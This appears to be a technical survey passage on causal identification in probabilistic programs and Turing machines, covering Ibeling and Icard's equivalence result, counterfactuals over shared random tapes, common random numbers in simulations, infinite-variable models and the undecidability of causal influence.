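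An intervention is a computable function that turns one machine into another. For do(X=1), the new machine writes 1 in the square for X and then runs the old machine, ignoring any attempt to write to that square. Evaluating a counterfactual means running the original and altered machines on the same coin flips. The probability of a counterfactual statement is the total probability of the infinite sequences of flips that make it true.

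Fair coins can also produce other probabilities, such as 1/3. The machine reads two flips. The event happens on 00 and does not happen on 01 or 10, and on 11 the machine reads two more flips. No fixed number of flips would be enough, because n flips only give multiples of 1/2^n. The machine runs forever if every flip is 1, but this has probability zero. Ibeling shows that if a machine halts with probability 1 under every intervention, the sequences on which it runs forever don't affect the laws of reasoning about probabilities.

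### When a machine matches a structural causal model

A Turing machine can do things that no structural causal model can. For example, it can detect an intervention on X by trying to change the square for X and checking whether the value changed, then set Y to 1 only if the attempt failed. Fixing X at the value it would have had anyway would then change Y. This is impossible in a structural causal model, because the function for Y receives the same inputs with or without the intervention.

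Ibeling and Icard therefore put the variables on a separate tape where the machine can write each value only once. This is not enough, since the machine could still check whether the square for X already has a value before it writes one. They also require the following:

- Fixing variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- Every variable gets a value under every intervention that a program can specify, including interventions on infinitely many variables.
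- Influence is well-founded, which means that no variable influences itself through a loop and no chain of causes goes back forever.

Ibeling and Icard (2020) prove that these machines are equivalent to computable structural causal models, which are acyclic models whose noise is an infinite sequence of fair coin flips and whose functions a single program can compute. For every such model, there is a machine that meets the three conditions and has the same distribution of the variables under every computable intervention, and every such machine has a matching model.

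The proof fixes the sequence of flips and constructs each from the other:

- To turn a model into a machine, go through the variables one after another. Whenever the function for a variable asks for the value of an earlier one, compute that one first.
- To turn a machine into a model, define the function for X as follows. Run the machine with every other variable fixed at its given value, and return whatever the machine writes for X.

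The theorem compares distributions under one intervention at a time. But the proof uses the same flips for every intervention, so the machine and the model also agree on counterfactuals that involve several worlds.

### The noise restrictions behind identification

Ibeling and Icard noted in 2019 that their axioms include every principle about counterfactuals that Shpitser and Pearl's identification algorithm uses. They still called the extension of do-calculus to simulation programs "less clear", because identification algorithms make specific assumptions about exogenous variables, for example that each one affects only two observed variables. Extending do-calculus would require ensuring that programs or Turing machines satisfy similar restrictions.

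A Turing machine's coin flips are independent, as Shpitser and Pearl require. A machine can store one flip and use it to compute ten variables, which breaks their rule that each exogenous variable enters at most two functions. ID does not need that rule if the diagram has a bidirected edge between every two variables that use the same flip. Drawing that diagram is harder, because which flip a variable uses can depend on what happened earlier in the run.

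Later work has mostly avoided this problem. Ibeling and Icard (2020) derive effects from axioms and take the causal assumptions as given, so their result does not establish which assumptions a particular machine satisfies. Kivva and colleagues (2026) keep the convention of two children per unobserved variable, but say that their results also hold for general models.

*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) builds the ID algorithm into a probabilistic programming language. According to Román, earlier theoretical work on the meaning of causal programs did not explicitly address identifiability. The user supplies data and a diagram in which every hidden variable has exactly two visible children. The "intervene" command then generates a program that computes the effect from the data, or reports an error if the effect is not identifiable.

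In one of Román's examples, treatment A succeeds in 81% of cases and treatment B in 84%, but doctors gave A to most of the patients with the more difficult variant of the disease. Adjusting for the variant gives 87% for A and 80% for B. The user has to know that the variant influences both treatment and recovery, because the language does not derive the diagram from the program that produced the data.

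Violations of positivity can also go unnoticed in this language. When a step conditions on something that never occurs, the language drops that case and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the smoking example with no tar among non-smokers, it would use the smokers' cancer rate for everyone with tar and give an effect of 0.60, although the data are consistent with any effect from 0.32 to 0.72.

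### One random tape in several worlds

The following machine reads its coin flips in order:

1. Set X to the first flip.
2. If X is 1, set W to the next flip. If X is 0, set W to 0 without reading a flip.
3. Set Y to the next unread flip.

Under do(X=0), Y is the second flip. Under do(X=1), W is the second flip and Y is the third.

| Flips 2 and 3 | W, Y under do(X=0) | W, Y under do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|
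| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Y under do(X=0) always equals W under do(X=1), so P(Y_0=1, W_1=0) is 0. If W and Y had independent noise, this probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Suppose X is a vaccine, W is a side effect that only vaccinated people can have, and Y is catching an unrelated cold next winter. This program then implies that the people who would catch the cold without the vaccine are exactly those who would have the side effect with it.

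No experiment that sets X would reveal the problem, since W and Y are independent under each intervention. The machine also meets Ibeling and Icard's conditions. The matching structural causal model has the arrows X → W and X → Y and a bidirected edge W ↔ Y, because the second flip enters the functions for both W and Y. With this diagram, ID* correctly fails on the query. But a programmer who thinks of each draw as new randomness would leave out the bidirected edge, and ID* would then return 1/4. ID would still be right, because it needs independence only within one world.

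Giving each variable its own flips fixes this, even with infinitely many variables. For example, the first variable can use flips 1, 3, 5, and so on, the second 2, 6, 10, and so on, and the third 4, 12, 20, and so on. Each flip then belongs to exactly one variable, and every variable has infinitely many. If two variables are supposed to have an unobserved common cause, that cause gets its own flips, and the diagram gets a bidirected edge between the two variables. With separate flips for W and Y, P(Y_0=1, W_1=0) in the example would be 1/4.

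*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains how the same problem occurs in epidemic simulations. Modellers often run a simulation with and without a vaccine from the same seed, so that luck affects both runs equally. If the outcome has a variance of 1 in each run and the runs have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 for unrelated runs. But the program makes an extra random draw for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works, so even a placebo would change who infects whom. Each run still simulates its own scenario correctly, but comparing the two runs person by person is meaningless.

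Buffalo and colleagues call a simulation execution-invariant if every random event that occurs in both scenarios gets the same noise in both. They compute each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 infects person 40 on day 9". A label that identified only the line of code would not be enough, because one line handles every pair of people on every day. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) similarly uses separate random numbers for each decision by each person at each time step. Some events have no counterpart in the other scenario, such as the infection of a child whose parent survived only because of the vaccine.

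With this repair, a modeller can see which infections the vaccine prevented in the simulation. Which infections count as prevented still depends on how the program turns a random draw into an outcome, as it would for any random operation. In Buffalo and colleagues' example, a person becomes infected when the draw is below the infection probability, so a vaccine that lowers the probability never causes an infection.

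### Infinitely many variables

A query about a model with infinitely many variables reduces to a finite problem if the query variables have finitely many ancestors. Nothing outside this set of ancestors influences anything inside it, so the functions for these variables form a finite structural causal model by themselves. ID and ID* can then run on the corresponding part of the diagram.

Completeness also carries over. If an algorithm fails, there are two finite models that agree on the data and disagree on the query. Adding an independent fair coin for each of the other variables extends them to models of the whole diagram that still agree on the data and disagree on the query. Positivity must now mean that every combination of values of finitely many variables has positive probability, since any particular infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero. The radar model violates even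 this condition, because the 78th aircraft never has a position when the 77th does not exist.

Time series are a common case. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (Jahn, Karnik and Schulman, 2025) studies diagrams in which the same variables and edges repeat at every time step from a first step onwards. The effect of X on a later Y depends only on the diagram up to the time of Y. But bidirected edges can connect X and Y through variables from long before X and so form a hedge. In a model of the Earth's climate, a naive search for hedges would have to go back to the start of Earth's history.

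Jahn and colleagues prove that a segment of limited length is enough. A very long hedge must look essentially the same at two different times, because there are only finitely many ways it can look at any one time. Cutting out everything between those two times gives a shorter hedge. With w variables per step and edges that span at most L steps, it is enough to go back

C = L × 2^(Lw) × (Lw + 1)^(2Lw + 2)

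steps before X. The same argument shows that one can check whether the effect of X on Y is identifiable at every future time by checking only the first C steps.

The bound is far too large to be practical, since C is already 524,288 for three variables per step and edges that span one step. It may also be much larger than necessary. In the worst diagrams that Jahn and colleagues could construct, the number of steps needed grows only linearly with w.

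If a time series has no first step, every variable can have infinitely many ancestors. *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory* (2023) shows how to find the latent projection of such a graph onto a finite window of time if the causal structure is the same at every step. All the identification results for finite graphs then apply to the projection, as long as the independences that the infinite graph implies hold in the data. Variables outside the window count as unobserved, so an effect could be unidentifiable from the window but identifiable from a longer record.

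Ibeling and Icard's machines exclude causal chains without a beginning. Their example is an infinite list of assumptions in which X_1 determines X_0, X_2 determines X_1, and so on. For any finite number of these assumptions, some model satisfies them all, but no model in their class satisfies the whole list, because the chain of causes would never start.

These machines can still have variables with infinitely many parents. For example, let X_1, X_2 and so on be fair coins. To set Y, the machine flips another fair coin until it lands heads, then copies X_n, where n is the number of flips. Each run uses only one X, but it could be any of them, so Y has infinitely many parents and the reduction to finitely many ancestors doesn't apply to it. The machine copies X_3 with probability 1/8, so P(Y=1 | do(X_3=1)) = 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16.

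Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a model in which Y is 1 if infinitely many of the variables X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on are 1, and 0 otherwise. The X's together determine Y, but changing finitely many of them never changes it. If an arrow meant only that changing a single variable can change another, the diagram would have no arrow into Y. No Turing machine can compute this function, because the machine would have to write Y after reading finitely many of the X's, and the rest could still make the answer wrong. Requiring functions to be computable therefore excludes such models.

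### Questions that no algorithm can decide

A diagram for a program should show which variables influence which others, but no algorithm can work this out from the code of every program. Such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every machine whether it eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Let M be any Turing machine, and let X be a coin flip. For each number n, let Y_n copy X if M halts at exactly step n, and let Y_n be 0 otherwise. A program can compute any Y_n by running M for n steps, so every variable gets a value under every intervention. The same run shows whether X influences that Y_n. But X influences at least one Y_n if and only if M eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether X influences any Y_n.

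Influence can be undecidable even in programs with only two observed variables, X and Y. Suppose a program sets Y by flipping a coin until it lands heads, then running a Turing machine M for as many steps as there were flips. If M has halted by then, the program copies X to Y. Otherwise it sets Y to 0. The program stops with probability 1, but X influences Y if and only if M eventually halts. This confirms Ibeling and Icard's remark that influence in programs may be undecidable.

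We can still estimate the effect of X on Y as accurately as we like. If M has not halted after 20 steps, X can affect Y only when the first 20 flips are all tails, which happens less than once in a million runs. But no algorithm can always decide whether the effect is exactly zero.

ID always stops because its input is a finite diagram. A researcher with the code can draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the code for Y mentions X. This can add unnecessary arrows, which never make ID's formulas wrong but can make ID fail. For example, if X and Y share noise, P(y | do(x)) is unidentifiable with the arrow but equals P(y) without it.

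Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, prove that causal models with infinitely many variables can simulate every Turing machine, even if each variable's next value depends on the previous values of only finitely many variables. One variable represents the machine's state, and the others represent the squares of its tape, numbered by their position relative to the square that the machine is reading. When the machine moves one square to the right, each tape variable takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, except that the variable just left of the machine takes the symbol it has just written.

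These models have no exogenous variables. Some of their equations allow several possible next values but assign them no probabilities, so the theorem does not address identification. The undecidability comes from asking whether something will eventually happen, a question that includes the halting problem. Gladyshev and colleagues note that one can decide whether a value at one step caused a value at another fixed step by running the model that far with and without the change. A deterministic model with finitely many variables has finitely many possible states, so one can run it until a state repeats and know everything that will ever happen.
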